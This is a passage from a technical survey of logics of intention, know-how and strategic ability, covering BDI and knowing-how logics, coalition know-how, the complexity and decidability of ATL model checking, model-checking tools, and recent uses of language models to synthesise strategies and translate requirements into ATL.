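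Khaitovich and Özgün object with the example of a clerk with a pile of 48 train tickets, one for each hour of the day at each of two platforms. A customer asks for train (2;13), which leaves from platform 2 at 13:00. The clerk intends to sell a ticket for that train but gives no thought to the platform or the time. If a problem is only a division of worlds, choosing the train also settles the platform and the time, so the clerk would have to intend those too.

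In the new account, whether a statement belongs to a problem depends only on the basic facts it mentions, so the logic cannot distinguish equivalent statements that mention the same facts. The modeller also decides which facts belong to which problems, so the model includes no explanation of why pain lies outside the patient's problem.

The third principle can also make a side effect intended again. Suppose the patient is choosing between a painful filling and a painless extraction, and wants to avoid pain if she can. Her problem now includes "she is not in pain", and therefore also "she is in pain", because a problem that includes a statement also includes its negation. If she chooses the filling, the logic implies that she intends the pain. But a patient who weighs the pain and accepts it for the sake of her tooth does not intend it any more than one who never thinks about it. Handling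 this case requires a formal theory of control, which Khaitovich and Özgün leave to future work.

### Theory and software

Herzig, Lorini, Laurent Perrussel and Zhanhao Xiao reviewed the field in *BDI Logics for BDI Architectures* (2017) and found three lasting problems. The logics and the software had developed separately, with little benefit to each other, as Rao and Georgeff had already complained in 1995. Few formal theories covered the revision of intentions, or the fact that people's desires often conflict. Few connected intention with related subjects such as automated planning and belief revision. The database theories do connect intention with belief revision, but they are still far from the plan libraries that agent programmers use.

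Leask's *GROVE* (2021) starts from those libraries and models an agent whose goals each come with a tree of plans and subgoals. The agent works out the sequences of steps that would achieve its goals and the ways of interleaving them, excludes the interleavings it could not execute, and commits to the one it most prefers among the rest.

Leask illustrates the task with a Mars rover that is on its way to collect several rocks when it notices another. The decision to collect the new rock depends on whether there is room for it and, if not, on which rocks the rover prefers. When the rock turns out to be the tip of a buried boulder, the rover should drop its intention to collect it. Later, the rover's wheels slip and a rock falls into the collection bin by accident. The rover should then drop its intention to deposit that rock, since the goal has been achieved, though not as intended.

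The revision postulates don't account for preferences, so Motamed and colleagues' Theo must accept the latest intention if it is coherent. A Theo built on GROVE could refuse the drink because he would rather hear the band. However, the designer has to supply the preferences, and considering every possible future may take too much computation. Leask therefore adds a version that examines only a sample of futures, and states conditions under which it still commits to a rational choice.

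An agent must also decide how often to reconsider its intentions. Leask reviews experiments by David Kinny and Georgeff in which agents that dropped impossible intentions at once usually did better than blindly committed ones. The most effective agents reconsidered only after certain changes in their environment.

*A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents* (Cao, 2025) tries to narrow the gap from the side of logic. Its logic, BPICTL, adds belief, preference and intention to computation tree logic, so that engineers could check an agent's attitudes as well as its behaviour over time. The paper gives a complete set of axioms and a model-checking algorithm. In BPICTL, an agent that intends φ must prefer φ, believe that φ is false now, and believe that φ can become true. It must also intend any statement it believes to be equivalent to φ. The taxpayer is a counterexample to this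 last condition.

Together, these conditions have a much worse consequence, which is that no agent can intend anything:

1. Suppose the patient intends to have her tooth filled. She then believes that it is not filled now.
2. She also believes that no contradiction is true. If she believes two statements to be false, she believes that they are equivalent, because "if and only if" is true between any two false statements.
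3. She therefore believes that "my tooth is filled" is equivalent to a contradiction, so she must intend the contradiction.
4. She must then believe that the contradiction can become true, which is impossible because her beliefs are consistent.

Cao's sample model satisfies the conditions because its agents have no intentions. A natural repair is to transfer an intention only when the agent believes that the two statements are equivalent now and at every future time. The patient believes that her tooth can be filled and that a contradiction can never be true, so step 3 would no longer follow. The taxpayer would still have to intend the ceremonies, because she believes that the monarch will always pay for them out of her taxes.

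## Logics of knowing how, from 2015

Cao's logic, like ATEL, had problems because it linked several operators. To express ability de re, ATEL's successors needed either formulas evaluated at sets of states or many new operators. In *A Logic of Knowing How*, Yanjing Wang (2015) instead treated "knows how to achieve φ" as a single operator and asked what laws it obeys.

### One operator instead of two

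Wang's survey *Beyond knowing that* (2016) attributes the problem to the order of the quantifier and the knowledge operator. Adding K to ATL expresses de dicto knowledge that some strategy works, but know-how requires de re knowledge of a particular strategy that it works. Logicians had met the same problem with knowing what a password is. Hintikka's approach gives the formula "there is an x such that the agent knows that x is the password", but others replaced this with a single operator applied directly to the password. The resulting language is less expressive, but its laws are easier to isolate, and it avoids old philosophical disputes about mixing quantifiers with knowledge.

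Wang applies this method to knowing how to achieve goals such as opening a door, baking a cake or proving a theorem, but not to knowing how a computer works or how to speak English. Even for goals, know-how is not quite the same as ability. A chef who has run out of sugar still knows how to bake the cake but cannot do it now. Someone who happened to buy the winning lottery ticket was able to win but did not know how to. Wang handles the chef's case by adding a precondition ("given the ingredients") and the lottery case by requiring a plan that cannot fail.

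The formula Kh(ψ, φ) means that the agent knows how to achieve φ given ψ. A model consists of states, the basic facts true at each, and arrows labelled with actions. An action may have several arrows from one state if the agent cannot control the result. There is no relation of indistinguishability, because the arrows already represent what the agent knows about its actions. A plan is a finite sequence of actions, which may be empty. The definition is:

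Kh(ψ, φ) is true if and only if there is a single plan that, started in any state where ψ is true, never gets stuck and ends only in states where φ is true.

A plan never gets stuck if its next action is available whatever has happened so far. Suppose action a may lead to either of two states, and action b is possible at only one of them, where it leads to the goal. Every completed run of "a, then b" reaches the goal, but some runs stop after a, so the plan does not count.

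In the safe example, the plan "type 0" makes Kh(code 0, open) true, and "type 1" makes Kh(code 1, open) true. Kh(code 0 ∨ code 1, open) is false because no single plan works from both states. So the definition in effect requires a uniform strategy, but the precondition, rather than the robber's uncertainty, determines which states the strategy must work from.

### Two goals, one patient

An agent may know how to achieve each of two goals without knowing how to achieve both. The graph below adapts an example from a later paper on groups. A patient has pain and a fever, and can take only one of two drugs.

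| State | Pain | Fever | Drug a may lead to | Drug b may lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ill | Yes | Yes | feverish or well | aching or well |
| feverish | No | Yes | not available | not available |
| aching | Yes | No | not available | not available |
| well | No | No | not available | not available |

Given that the patient is ill, the doctor knows how to remove the pain (drug a) and how to remove the fever (drug b). Either drug may remove both symptoms, but neither is sure to, and a plan that uses both drugs cannot continue after the first. So Kh(ill, no pain) and Kh(ill, no fever) are true, but Kh(ill, no pain ∧ no fever) is false.

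The characteristic laws of the logic are as follows, where U φ means that φ is true at every state.

| Principle | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| U(φ → ψ) → Kh(φ, ψ) | If ψ is true wherever φ is, the agent can achieve ψ given φ by doing nothing |
| (Kh(φ, χ) ∧ Kh(χ, ψ)) → Kh(φ, ψ) | An agent can carry out one plan after another |
| Kh(φ, ψ) → U Kh(φ, ψ), and the same for ¬Kh(φ, ψ) | Whether the agent knows how does not depend on the actual state |

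Uφ abbreviates Kh(¬φ, ⊥), where ⊥ is a contradiction. A plan that never gets stuck must end in some state, and a contradiction is true in no state, so a plan for reaching ⊥ from the ¬φ states can exist only if there are no such states. Wang proves that these principles, with the usual laws for U, generate all the valid formulas.

Wang also raises two doubts about the logic. One is that the first principle implies that people know how to digest their food, because digestion happens without their doing anything. A stronger operator excludes such cases by also requiring that φ does not already guarantee ψ. The other doubt is about a new kind of logical omniscience, in which an agent counts as knowing how if its actions could be combined into a successful plan, even if the plan has forty steps and the agent has never thought of it.

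### Plans that depend on what the agent finds out

Fixed sequences of actions do not suit agents who can observe their situation before choosing what to do. *Strategically Knowing How* (Fervari, Herzig and colleagues, 2017) describes a doctor whose patient is in pain and may have an allergy. If the patient does not have the allergy, pills will cure the pain and surgery is not an option. If the patient has it, surgery will cure the pain, but pills may do nothing. The doctor can test for the allergy. "Test, then give pills" may fail, and "test, then operate" may be impossible to complete, but the doctor knows how to cure the pain by testing first and choosing the treatment based on the result.

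Their language contains the ordinary K as well as an operator Kh φ without a precondition, which is true or false at a particular state. A strategy assigns actions to cells of indistinguishable states, and each action must be available throughout its cell. The agent stops when it reaches a cell with no action assigned. The clause is:

Kh φ is true at s if and only if the agent has a strategy that, starting from its cell at s, always ends after finitely many steps in a cell where φ is true at every state.

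Stopping at the right time can be part of know-how. The doctor knows how to ensure that the patient is in pain if and only if he has the allergy. To do this, the doctor tests the patient, gives him pills if he has no allergy, and otherwise does nothing.

*Knowing How to Plan* (2021) points out that Wang's conditional know-how is not simply K ψ → Kh φ in this language. That formula is true of anyone who does not know ψ, including someone with no plan.

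Several new laws connect the two operators:

| Principle | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| K φ → Kh φ | If the agent knows φ already, it can achieve φ by doing nothing |
| Kh φ → K Kh φ | An agent that knows how knows that it does |
| Kh φ → Kh K φ | The agent can reach φ in such a way that it will know φ is true |
| Kh Kh φ → Kh φ | An agent that knows how to reach a state of knowing how already knows how |

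Moore had written a version of the last principle into his definition of ability. Here it follows from the truth clause. In the proof, the agent follows its first strategy to the end and then switches to a second one that suits the cell it has reached. But a strategy assigns only one action to each cell, and two of these second strategies may assign different actions to the same cell, or one may continue from a cell where another stops. Fervari and colleagues therefore put the second strategies in order and add them one by one. If an earlier strategy already covers a cell, or ends there, the later one changes nothing at that cell, which is safe because the earlier strategy already leads to φ from there.

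The principle also removes an oddity of ATL with uniform strategies, in which the robber gained a winning strategy just by waiting. Under the principle, if waiting were enough to give him know-how, he would already have it. In this logic he lacks know-how until he learns the code, even after the banker has set it.

Fervari and colleagues mention a counterexample to the principle for other kinds of know-how. Someone may know how to become a person who knows how to swim, by enrolling in an excellent course, without knowing how to swim now. The principle is more plausible for a goal such as being on the other side of a lake, since someone who can take the course and then swim across knows a way to get there. The third principle in the table assumes that agents do not forget. Without this assumption, it can fail, since a sober person may know how to get drunk without knowing how to reach a state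 in which he knows that he is drunk.

### Coalitions that know how

Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, developed a know-how logic for coalitions, limited to one step at a time. It has three operators for each coalition C. K_C is distributed knowledge, and S_C φ means that C has a joint action that ensures φ next, as in Coalition Logic. The third operator is for know-how:

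H_C φ is true at s if and only if C has a single joint action that ensures φ in the next state, whatever the other agents do, from every state that no member of C can distinguish from s.

In one of their examples, agents a, b and c each vote left or right, and the majority decides. A majority for left wins a prize at state 1, and a majority for right wins it at states 2 and 3. Agents a and b cannot tell 1 from 2, and b and c cannot tell 2 from 3. At state 2, the coalitions compare as follows:

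| Coalition C | Can ensure the prize (S_C) | Knows that it can (K_C S_C) | Knows how (H_C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one agent | No | No | No |
| a and b | Yes | Yes | No |
| b and c | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| a and c | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Agents a and b would have to vote left at state 1 and right at state 2. Voting right works for b and c in both states they consider possible. Agents a and c can identify the state by pooling what they know, since c rules out state 1 and a rules out state 3. The three columns correspond to levels of ability that Jamroga and Ågotnes separated using constructive knowledge, but here each formula is true or false at a single state.

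The central law is the cooperation axiom:

H_C(φ → ψ) → (H_D φ → H_{C∪D} ψ), if C and D have no member in common.

Equivalently, if C knows how to achieve φ and D knows how to achieve ψ, then together they know how to achieve φ ∧ ψ, which is superadditivity with knowledge added.

To test it, suppose that two doctors treat the patient who has pain and a fever, and that he can now take both drugs at once. Doctor 1 knows that drug a will remove the pain whatever doctor 2 does, and doctor 2 knows that drug b will remove the fever whatever doctor 1 does. Each may be unsure about other aspects of the patient's condition.

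1. Any state that the doctors cannot rule out together is one that neither can rule out alone.
2. Drug a therefore removes the pain in every such state, and drug b removes the fever.
3. If they give both drugs, the next state is a possible result of each doctor's action, so the patient has neither pain nor fever.

The doctors therefore know how to cure him, as the axiom requires. The single doctor did not know how, because one agent cannot take two actions at once. However, a coalition can combine two goals if it knows that one is unavoidable. If C knows that φ will be true next whatever anyone does, and knows how to achieve ψ, then C knows how to achieve φ ∧ ψ. Naumov and Tao call this perhaps the most unexpected of their principles.

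The principle that Kh Kh φ implies Kh φ has no counterpart here, because H_C H_C φ concerns a result two steps away and H_C φ concerns only the next step.

### Cooperation over several steps

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Distributed Knowing How*, combined coalitions with conditional plans of any finite length. In their models a group has three kinds of action:

- Some actions belong only to the group as a whole. Two people can manoeuvre a heavy couch around a corner, but neither can do half of it alone.
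- The group can use any action of its members or subgroups. One mathematician may prove a lemma, and another may then use it to prove a theorem.
- Separate members or subgroups can act at the same time. The possible results are then those that each action allows. In the patient's graph, drug a allows "feverish" and "well", and drug b allows "aching" and "well", so only "well" remains when two doctors give both.

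Kh_G φ is true if the group G has a strategy made up of these actions and its members have distributed knowledge that this strategy is sure to end with φ true.

The cooperation axiom is no longer valid. One of the two reasons Liu and Wang give is that the two groups' plans may take different numbers of steps. Suppose doctor 1 has an injection that relieves the patient's pain for one step, but works only if given at the start. Doctor 2 has a treatment that brings down the fever in two steps. Each doctor knows how to achieve one goal, but the pain returns by the time the fever goes. This cannot happen in Naumov and Tao's logic, because both results concern the next state.

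Their other reason is that two actions may be impossible to perform together, even when each plan has only one step. If a door is ajar, Ann may know how to open it fully and Ben may know how to shut it, but there is no joint action that does both.

Naumov and Tao avoid the second problem by assuming that every combination of actions has a result. Their standard for know-how is also stricter. Ann has to succeed whatever Ben does, so she would not know how to open the door if he could prevent it from opening. Liu and Wang assume that agents outside a group do not affect the results of its actions, so Ann and Ben both count as knowing how. This weaker standard is one reason the axiom fails.

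Know-how can still be combined in sequence. Suppose one mathematician knows how to reach a state where the lemma is proved and where a colleague knows how to prove the theorem. Under Liu and Wang's axioms, a group knows how to do whatever its subgroups know how to do, so the pair knows how to reach a state where the pair knows how to prove the theorem. By the group version of Kh Kh φ → Kh φ, the pair already knows how to prove it.

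### Confusing one plan with another

In all these logics, an agent that lacks know-how either has no suitable action or does not know enough about the state it is in. Areces, Fervari and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic*, consider another kind of ignorance, in which the agent has a plan that works but cannot tell it from one that doesn't. For example, a baker can add milk and then flour, or flour and then milk, but may not realise that the order affects the cake.

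To represent this, they start from Wang's models and give each agent a set of plans it is aware of, divided into classes of plans that it cannot tell apart. The formula Kh_i(ψ, φ) is true if agent i has a class in which *every* plan achieves φ from every ψ-state without getting stuck. If the baker puts both orders in one class and only one of them makes a good cake, she does not know how to make one. Another baker in the same kitchen who puts the two orders in separate classes does know how.

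The difference also shows up when a robber knows that the code is 0 but finds that the labels on the keypad have worn off. In Wang's logic, Kh(code 0, open) is still true, because the plan "type 0" exists and works. If "type 0" and "type 1" are in the same class for him, Kh_r(code 0, open) is false, even though he knows the code.

Two of Wang's laws fail. An agent may be unaware of the empty plan, or may confuse it with others, so it need not know how to achieve what is already true. An agent may also know how to make batter from the ingredients and how to make a cake from batter, yet never have put the two plans together. This answers part of Wang's worry about omniscience. The replacement laws are weaker:

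- If Kh_i(ψ, φ) is true and ψ is true at some state, then φ is true at some state.
- If Kh_i(ψ, φ) is true, it stays true when we replace ψ with something that guarantees ψ, or φ with something that φ guarantees.

Areces and colleagues acknowledge that the second law still idealises agents, since an agent that knows how to achieve a goal also knows how to achieve everything that follows from it throughout the model. If each agent is aware of all plans and can tell them all apart, the semantics reduces to Wang's. Their logic is therefore more general, and weaker in that fewer formulas are valid.

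### What the operators can express

Know-how depends on more than which facts are true at which states. In *Satisfiability for Knowing How over Linear Plans is NP-complete*, Areces, Barceló and colleagues (2026) compare two models that have the same states and facts but differ in whether the agent has a plan from p to q. Kh(p, q) is true only in the model with the plan, although formulas built from U and basic facts have the same truth values in both.

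A more demanding operator can express still more. Li and Wang (2016), in *Achieving while maintaining*, add a condition that must hold along the way, as when a robber has to reach the safe without setting off an alarm. This operator is strictly more expressive than Wang's. The other logics differ in the kinds of operator they have:

| Logic | Know-how given a precondition | Knowledge of the current situation | Having a winning action without knowing which | Plans of several steps |
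|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Fervari and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naumov and Tao | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Liu and Wang | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Areces and colleagues (2023) | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The 2023 paper reports that a fragment of the coalition logic and the logic of Fervari and colleagues are incomparable, meaning each can express something the other cannot.

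None of these languages can name a plan, because actions appear only in the models. If we swapped the labels "type 0" and "type 1" throughout Wang's model of the safe, every formula would keep its truth value. We can express that the robber knows how to open the safe, but not that he knows how to open it by typing 0. Herzig's formulas with named actions can express the latter. In Herzig and Lorini's plant example, H_{1,2} alive is true, but we cannot tell from this whether the two people have settled on the same joint action.

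These logics also cannot express whether an agent intends to use what it knows. A doctor who is about to cure a patient and one who has decided not to treat him can satisfy exactly the same know-how formulas. To describe a robber who learns that the banker intends to set the code to 0, we would have to build the banker's intention into the states of the model, because the language has no counterpart to the supposition (str_b set 0).

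## What can be checked by computer, from 2004 to 2026

### Guessing a strategy whole

Checking an ATL formula against a model is fast when every agent sees the whole state, but it takes much more computation when agents see only part of it.

The basic ATL algorithm evaluates the states "code 0" and "code 1" separately. This does not work for a robber who cannot see the code, so a program has to test a whole uniform strategy at once. To test "always type 0", it deletes every transition on which the robber types 1, then checks whether all the remaining paths from the start lead to an open safe. The strategy fails because the path through "code 1" ends in jail, and "always type 1" likewise fails on the path through "code 0".

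Here there are only two strategies to test, but a robber who must choose between two actions in each of 30 situations has 2³⁰ uniform strategies, over a billion. An agent with full information has at least as many strategies, but the algorithm doesn't have to list them because it can pick a good action at each state separately. Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023), in *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them*, note that there are usually far more strategies than states, which makes brute-force search hopeless.

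Results by Schobbens in 2003 and by Jamroga and Jürgen Dix in 2006 established that model checking for ATLir, the version of ATL with uniform memoryless strategies, is Δ₂ᵖ-complete. This class builds on NP, which contains the problems where every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Deciding whether the robber has a winning uniform strategy is in NP, since the strategy itself is the proof.

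Formulas can also negate abilities and nest them, as in ⟨⟨b⟩⟩X ¬⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open, which means that the banker can bring about a state where the robber cannot open the safe. To evaluate this formula, a program must find the states where the robber has no strategy for opening the safe, and there may be no short proof that a strategy does not exist. Δ₂ᵖ contains the problems that a program could solve in polynomial time if an oracle instantly gave the yes or no answer to each of its NP questions.

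*I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the corresponding algorithm, which starts with the innermost ability operators and works outwards. For each operator, it guesses a uniform strategy, deletes the transitions that the strategy never uses and checks the remaining paths with the standard method for CTL. The number of guesses grows only linearly. "Complete" means that the problem is also at least as hard as any other in the class, so no algorithm can be fast on every model unless P = NP.

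### Two players with different views

Memoryless strategies are too weak for the driver at the two identical junctions. But if agents can remember everything they have observed, model checking becomes undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer for every model and formula. Alur and colleagues announced this result based on unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis, and many others repeated it. Dima and Ţiplea published the first proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011).

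Their proof turns any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a game with three agents. The machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. Agents 1 and 2 try to keep the game out of an error state forever, and the formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ok means that they have a strategy to do so. Agent 3 decides which path the game takes.

No single path contains the whole tape. At any given step, the state on one path records the first cell, the state on another records the second, and so on, with a separator path between each pair of neighbours. Agents 1 and 2 each see a signal that the other cannot see, and they can tell paths apart only by remembering when their own signal appeared. Suppose the machine moves its head one cell to the right:

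1. On the path for the cell under the head, agent 1 must perform the action that stands for this move, or the game enters the error state.
2. The separator path to the right looks the same to agent 1, so agent 1 performs the same action there, and the separator records the move.
3. On the separator path, agent 2 must now repeat the move to avoid the error state.
4. The path for the next cell looks the same to agent 2 as the separator path, so agent 2 performs the action there too, and the head arrives at the next cell.

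For a move to the left, the two agents swap roles. They can avoid the error state forever if and only if the machine never halts. A program that could always evaluate the formula could therefore decide whether any given machine halts, which Turing proved impossible. The strategies in this game are simple to compute, so Dima and Ţiplea attribute the undecidability mainly to what the agents cannot see.

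### Where the problem stays decidable

The simulation fails if agent 2 can also see agent 1's signal, because agent 2 can then tell the separator path from the path for the next cell. More generally, information is *hierarchical* if we can rank the players so that each one sees everything that those below it see. The simplest case is a team of one player. Games with hierarchical information are decidable even with perfect recall, and *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) relies on this fact.

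The problem is also decidable when all actions are public, a case that Francesco Belardinelli, Alessio Lomuscio, Aniello Murano and Sasha Rubin studied in 2017. Every agent sees what the others do, as in a card game where players hide their cards but bid openly, so agents can be uncertain only about how the game began.

Limiting agents' memory can also make checking decidable. Vester (2013), in *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies*, showed that checking ATL remains Δ₂ᵖ-complete when agents have a fixed amount of memory. One bit of memory is enough for the driver. If memory must be finite but can be of any size, the problem is undecidable again for three or more players. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) shows that checking is decidable with perfect recall and no fixed limit on the size of strategies if some resource always runs down.

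More expressive languages are computationally harder to check. According to *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), checking ATL* with memoryless strategies is PSPACE-complete whether or not agents see the whole state. The problem is undecidable when agents have perfect recall and imperfect information.

Even when agents see the whole state, checking full Strategy Logic with perfect recall takes more than the doubly exponential time needed for ATL*, because no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time as formulas grow. Its fragment One-Goal Strategy Logic is more expressive than ATL* but no harder to check, and the same is true of a second fragment, Simple-Goal Strategy Logic, compared with ATL. But One-Goal formulas allow only one goal for each group of strategy quantifiers, which excludes the formula for a Nash equilibrium because it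 compares what a player gets before and after switching strategies.

### Properties that compare runs

Security requirements often compare several runs of a system, so they cannot be verified by examining one run at a time. For example, a program does not leak a secret if any two runs with the same public input have the same public output, even if the secret differs between them. Such requirements are called *hyperproperties*, and Hyper Strategy Logic (HyperSL) extends Strategy Logic to express them.

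In *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (2025), Beutner and Finkbeiner prove that HyperSL and Strategy Logic with imperfect information are equivalent, in the sense that we can translate any model-checking problem for one into a model-checking problem for the other. The result excludes formulas that place a strategy quantifier inside a temporal operator.

One direction works because uniformity is a comparison between runs. A strategy is uniform if an agent following it acts the same way on any two runs for as long as they look the same to the agent. HyperSL can express this condition, so a formula can quantify over all strategies and then exclude those that are not uniform, such as the robber's "type whatever the code is". This requires the model to record each agent's last action and give every state a distinct label.

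The translation in the other direction uses several copies of the system running side by side, one for each run being compared. Each strategy can observe only its own copy, so an agent in one run cannot react to events in another. Model checking is undecidable for both logics, but the translations may let researchers transfer a decidable case from one to the other.

Knowledge also depends on comparing runs, since a spy knows a secret on a given run if the secret is true on every run that looks the same to the spy. Beutner and Finkbeiner turn such properties into games with one player for each run, where each player sees only the runs that the formula introduces earlier. The players' information is then hierarchical, so a program can solve the game. If the players who want the property to hold have a winning strategy, the property is true. The property may still be true when they have no such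 strategy, because they have to build their runs step by step without seeing the future. The method always finds the answer for properties of the form "there are runs such that, for all other runs …", such as the claim that the spy learns the secret on some run.

### Systems too large to list

These results give complexity in terms of the size of a complete list of states and transitions. Engineers usually describe a system with variables and rules for changing them, which can be exponentially shorter than the list. Model checking for ATL is EXP-complete on these compact descriptions, even when agents have full information, so it takes exponential time in the worst case.

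In 2015, Xiaowei Huang, Qingliang Chen and Kaile Su classified ATL and ATL* with imperfect information and memoryless strategies as NEXP-complete. NEXP is like NP, but allows exponentially long proofs and exponential time to check them. This seems natural, since a strategy for exponentially many states may be exponentially long.

*The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that both halves of the 2015 proof fail. The half meant to show that the problem was as hard as NEXP used a formula about a single step, which can be checked with only polynomial memory. The half meant to show that it was no harder used a computation that alternates many times between "some choice" and "every choice", which places the problem only in a class called AEXP(poly).

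The correct class is P^NEXP, the problems solvable in polynomial time with an oracle for NEXP. Δ₂ᵖ is defined the same way, with an oracle for NP. The table shows the new classification for uniform memoryless strategies.

| Logic | States listed one by one | Compact description |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition Logic, if a strategy must win from the actual state | P | PSPACE |
| Coalition Logic, if it must win from every state a member cannot rule out | between NP and Δ₂ᵖ | P^NEXP |
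| ATL | Δ₂ᵖ | P^NEXP |
| ATL* | PSPACE | P^NEXP |
| Strategy Logic with knowledge | PSPACE | AEXP(poly) |

The first two rows differ because of coalitions. If a strategy has to win only from the actual state, only the joint action in that state matters. If it has to win from every state that some member cannot rule out, one member may be able to distinguish states that another cannot, and so can act differently in each. The checker must then find a combination of the members' choices that works from all of these states. A single agent would need only one action for all the states it cannot tell apart.

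Checking ATL and checking ATL* are in the same complexity class when the system is given as a compact description, but not when it is given as a complete list. He and colleagues suggest that the difference on complete lists may explain why the model checker MCMAS supports ATL with imperfect information but not ATL*, and that their result could help extend MCMAS.

### Model checkers and partial answers

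MCMAS stores large sets of states compactly as binary decision diagrams but still goes through the uniform strategies one by one. *A Backward-traversal-based Approach for Symbolic Model Checking of Uniform Strategies* (2017) describes how to prune this search. The program builds a strategy piece by piece, choosing actions only for situations that the partial strategy can lead to. It discards a partial strategy if the agents could not complete it into a winning one even with full information. Huang and van der Meyden instead encode the strategies into the states of a larger model, where step-by-step computation works again.

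STV, a tool by Kurpiewski, Jamroga and others, can avoid an exhaustive search in two ways. The first, DominoDFS, discards a partial strategy if another one leaves fewer outcomes possible. The second replaces the formula with approximations that a program can compute step by step.

Jamroga and Kurpiewski also propose starting from a strategy that wins with full information and repairing it. Such a strategy may have conflicts, meaning different actions in states the agent cannot tell apart. Their program searches for changes that remove conflicts without making more outcomes possible, or that reduce the possible outcomes without adding conflicts. In tests on models where agents confused only a few states at a time, it found winning uniform strategies where the other methods consistently failed. But it cannot make up for missing information. The robber's full-information strategy has one conflict,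 between typing 0 and typing 1. Choosing either digit for both states removes the conflict but makes jail a possible outcome, so neither choice counts as an improvement.

An incomplete search can still be useful if the program can return "unknown". The answer is no if the coalition could not win even with full information, and yes if the search finds a winning uniform strategy. Otherwise the answer is unknown until the search is complete.

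*Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of monitoring a reactor as it runs. "The reactor will eventually be cool" is true as soon as it has cooled, and unknown until then. "The reactor will always be cool" can turn out false, but no finite observation can show that it is true. The paper shows how to reduce checks with three or more truth values to ordinary two-valued checks, including for uniform strategies, and the amount of computation grows only linearly with the number of values. Other researchers have used a third value to approximate perfect recall by limited memory. Since the full problem is undecidable, any such method must leave some cases unknown.

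A recent evaluation of STV indicates its practical limits. Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight*, modelled Perun, an 11.5-metre research rocket built by the Polish company SpaceForest, and checked whether it has a strategy for finishing its flight close to the planned course. At each step the rocket can keep its engine running or disengage it. Model A has full information and no probabilities, model B adds probabilities from flight data and simulations, and model C also limits the rocket to whole-number sensor readings. For B and C, the table gives the time to check that the rocket can succeed with a probability of at least 25%.

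| States | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,102 | 0.008 s | 4.5 s | 6.5 s |
| 2,209 | 0.023 s | 60 s | 80 s |
| 5,602 | 0.089 s | 1,022 s | 1,801 s |
| 11,210 | 0.119 s | over 4 hours | over 4 hours |

Most of the slowdown comes from the probabilities. Limiting what the rocket observes increases the time for model B by 35% to 76%. But the rocket is a single agent with two actions, so the experiment does not test the hard case of several agents with different views.

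The verdict can also depend on the length of the model's time step. In model B, the checker tested whether the rocket could, with at least 50% probability, be on course whenever its engine was disengaged. With steps of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 seconds, the answers were true, false, true and false. Each answer may be correct for its own model, but because the answer keeps changing with the step length, an engineer has little reason to trust any of them about the real rocket.

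### Language models as guessers and translators

When strategies are hard to find but easy to check, a program can use an unreliable source of guesses. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose *natural strategies*, short lists of rules that a person could follow. For a robber who sees the code, one is "if the code is 0, type 0; if the code is 1, type 1; otherwise wait". The agent acts on the first rule whose condition is true. The complexity of a strategy is the total size of its conditions, and the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^{≤k} φ means that coalition A can guarantee φ with a joint strategy of complexity at most k. The number of candidate strategies grows exponentially with k.

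In this system, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B reads a description of the game and writes a strategy, which VITAMIN, an open-source model checker for strategic logics, tests. If the strategy fails but a check in ordinary ATL shows that a winning strategy exists, the language model receives an explanation of the failure and tries again.

Five experts wrote the first test problems, and the team produced variations on them to reach 4,211. In an evaluation on 1,411 problems, the system was right in 92% of cases. It proposed a losing strategy in 41 cases, and in another 72 it found no strategy although ATL showed that one existed. These figures leave out 51 problems on which the language model ran out of space for its answer.

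Every strategy VITAMIN accepts is guaranteed to win, but when it finds none, one may still exist unless the ATL check has ruled out every strategy. Some of the 72 misses may have been correct, because the strategy that the ATL check showed to be possible might have needed more than k symbols. The study does not address imperfect information, because the conditions in these strategies can refer to any fact about the current state. For example, a robber who cannot see the code could still be given the rule "if the code is 0, type 0".

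The new system took about 200 seconds on a game with 50 states, a coalition of 11 agents and a limit of k = 100. An older tool, NatSTV, took about 312 seconds on 12 states with 3 agents and k = 10, and ran out of time on 14 states. The comparison is biased towards the new system, because NatSTV searches all the strategies within the limit, so a higher limit gives it more to search, while for the language model it only relaxes a restriction. On a game with 6 states, NatSTV took under a second and the new system about 70 seconds.

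Model checking also requires a formula that correctly states the intended requirement. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can translate English requirements into ATL and ATL*. Two experts wrote 1,100 English sentences with their formulas, and the team set aside 218 of these pairs for testing. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 translated 86% correctly. Qwen-Coder-7B, a much smaller model, reached 84% after training on 765 of the other pairs, up from 46%. The difference between 86% and 84% is too small to be meaningful on a test of this size.

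These scores are estimates because another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged every answer that did not exactly match the experts' formula, since a correct translation may use different names. It agreed with human experts on 82% of the 598 answers they checked, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance (κ = 0.59).

Both systems did worst on the 31 sentences with two readings, where the experts required a formula for each reading. GPT-5.4 scored 68% on these and Qwen-Coder-7B 63%. One example, "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area", may mean that each rover can stay safe by itself, or that the rovers can keep one another safe by cooperating. In ATL, the first reading implies the second, but not vice versa. An engineer who checks only the second may approve a design in which a single faulty rover can cause the others to enter a hazardous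 area.

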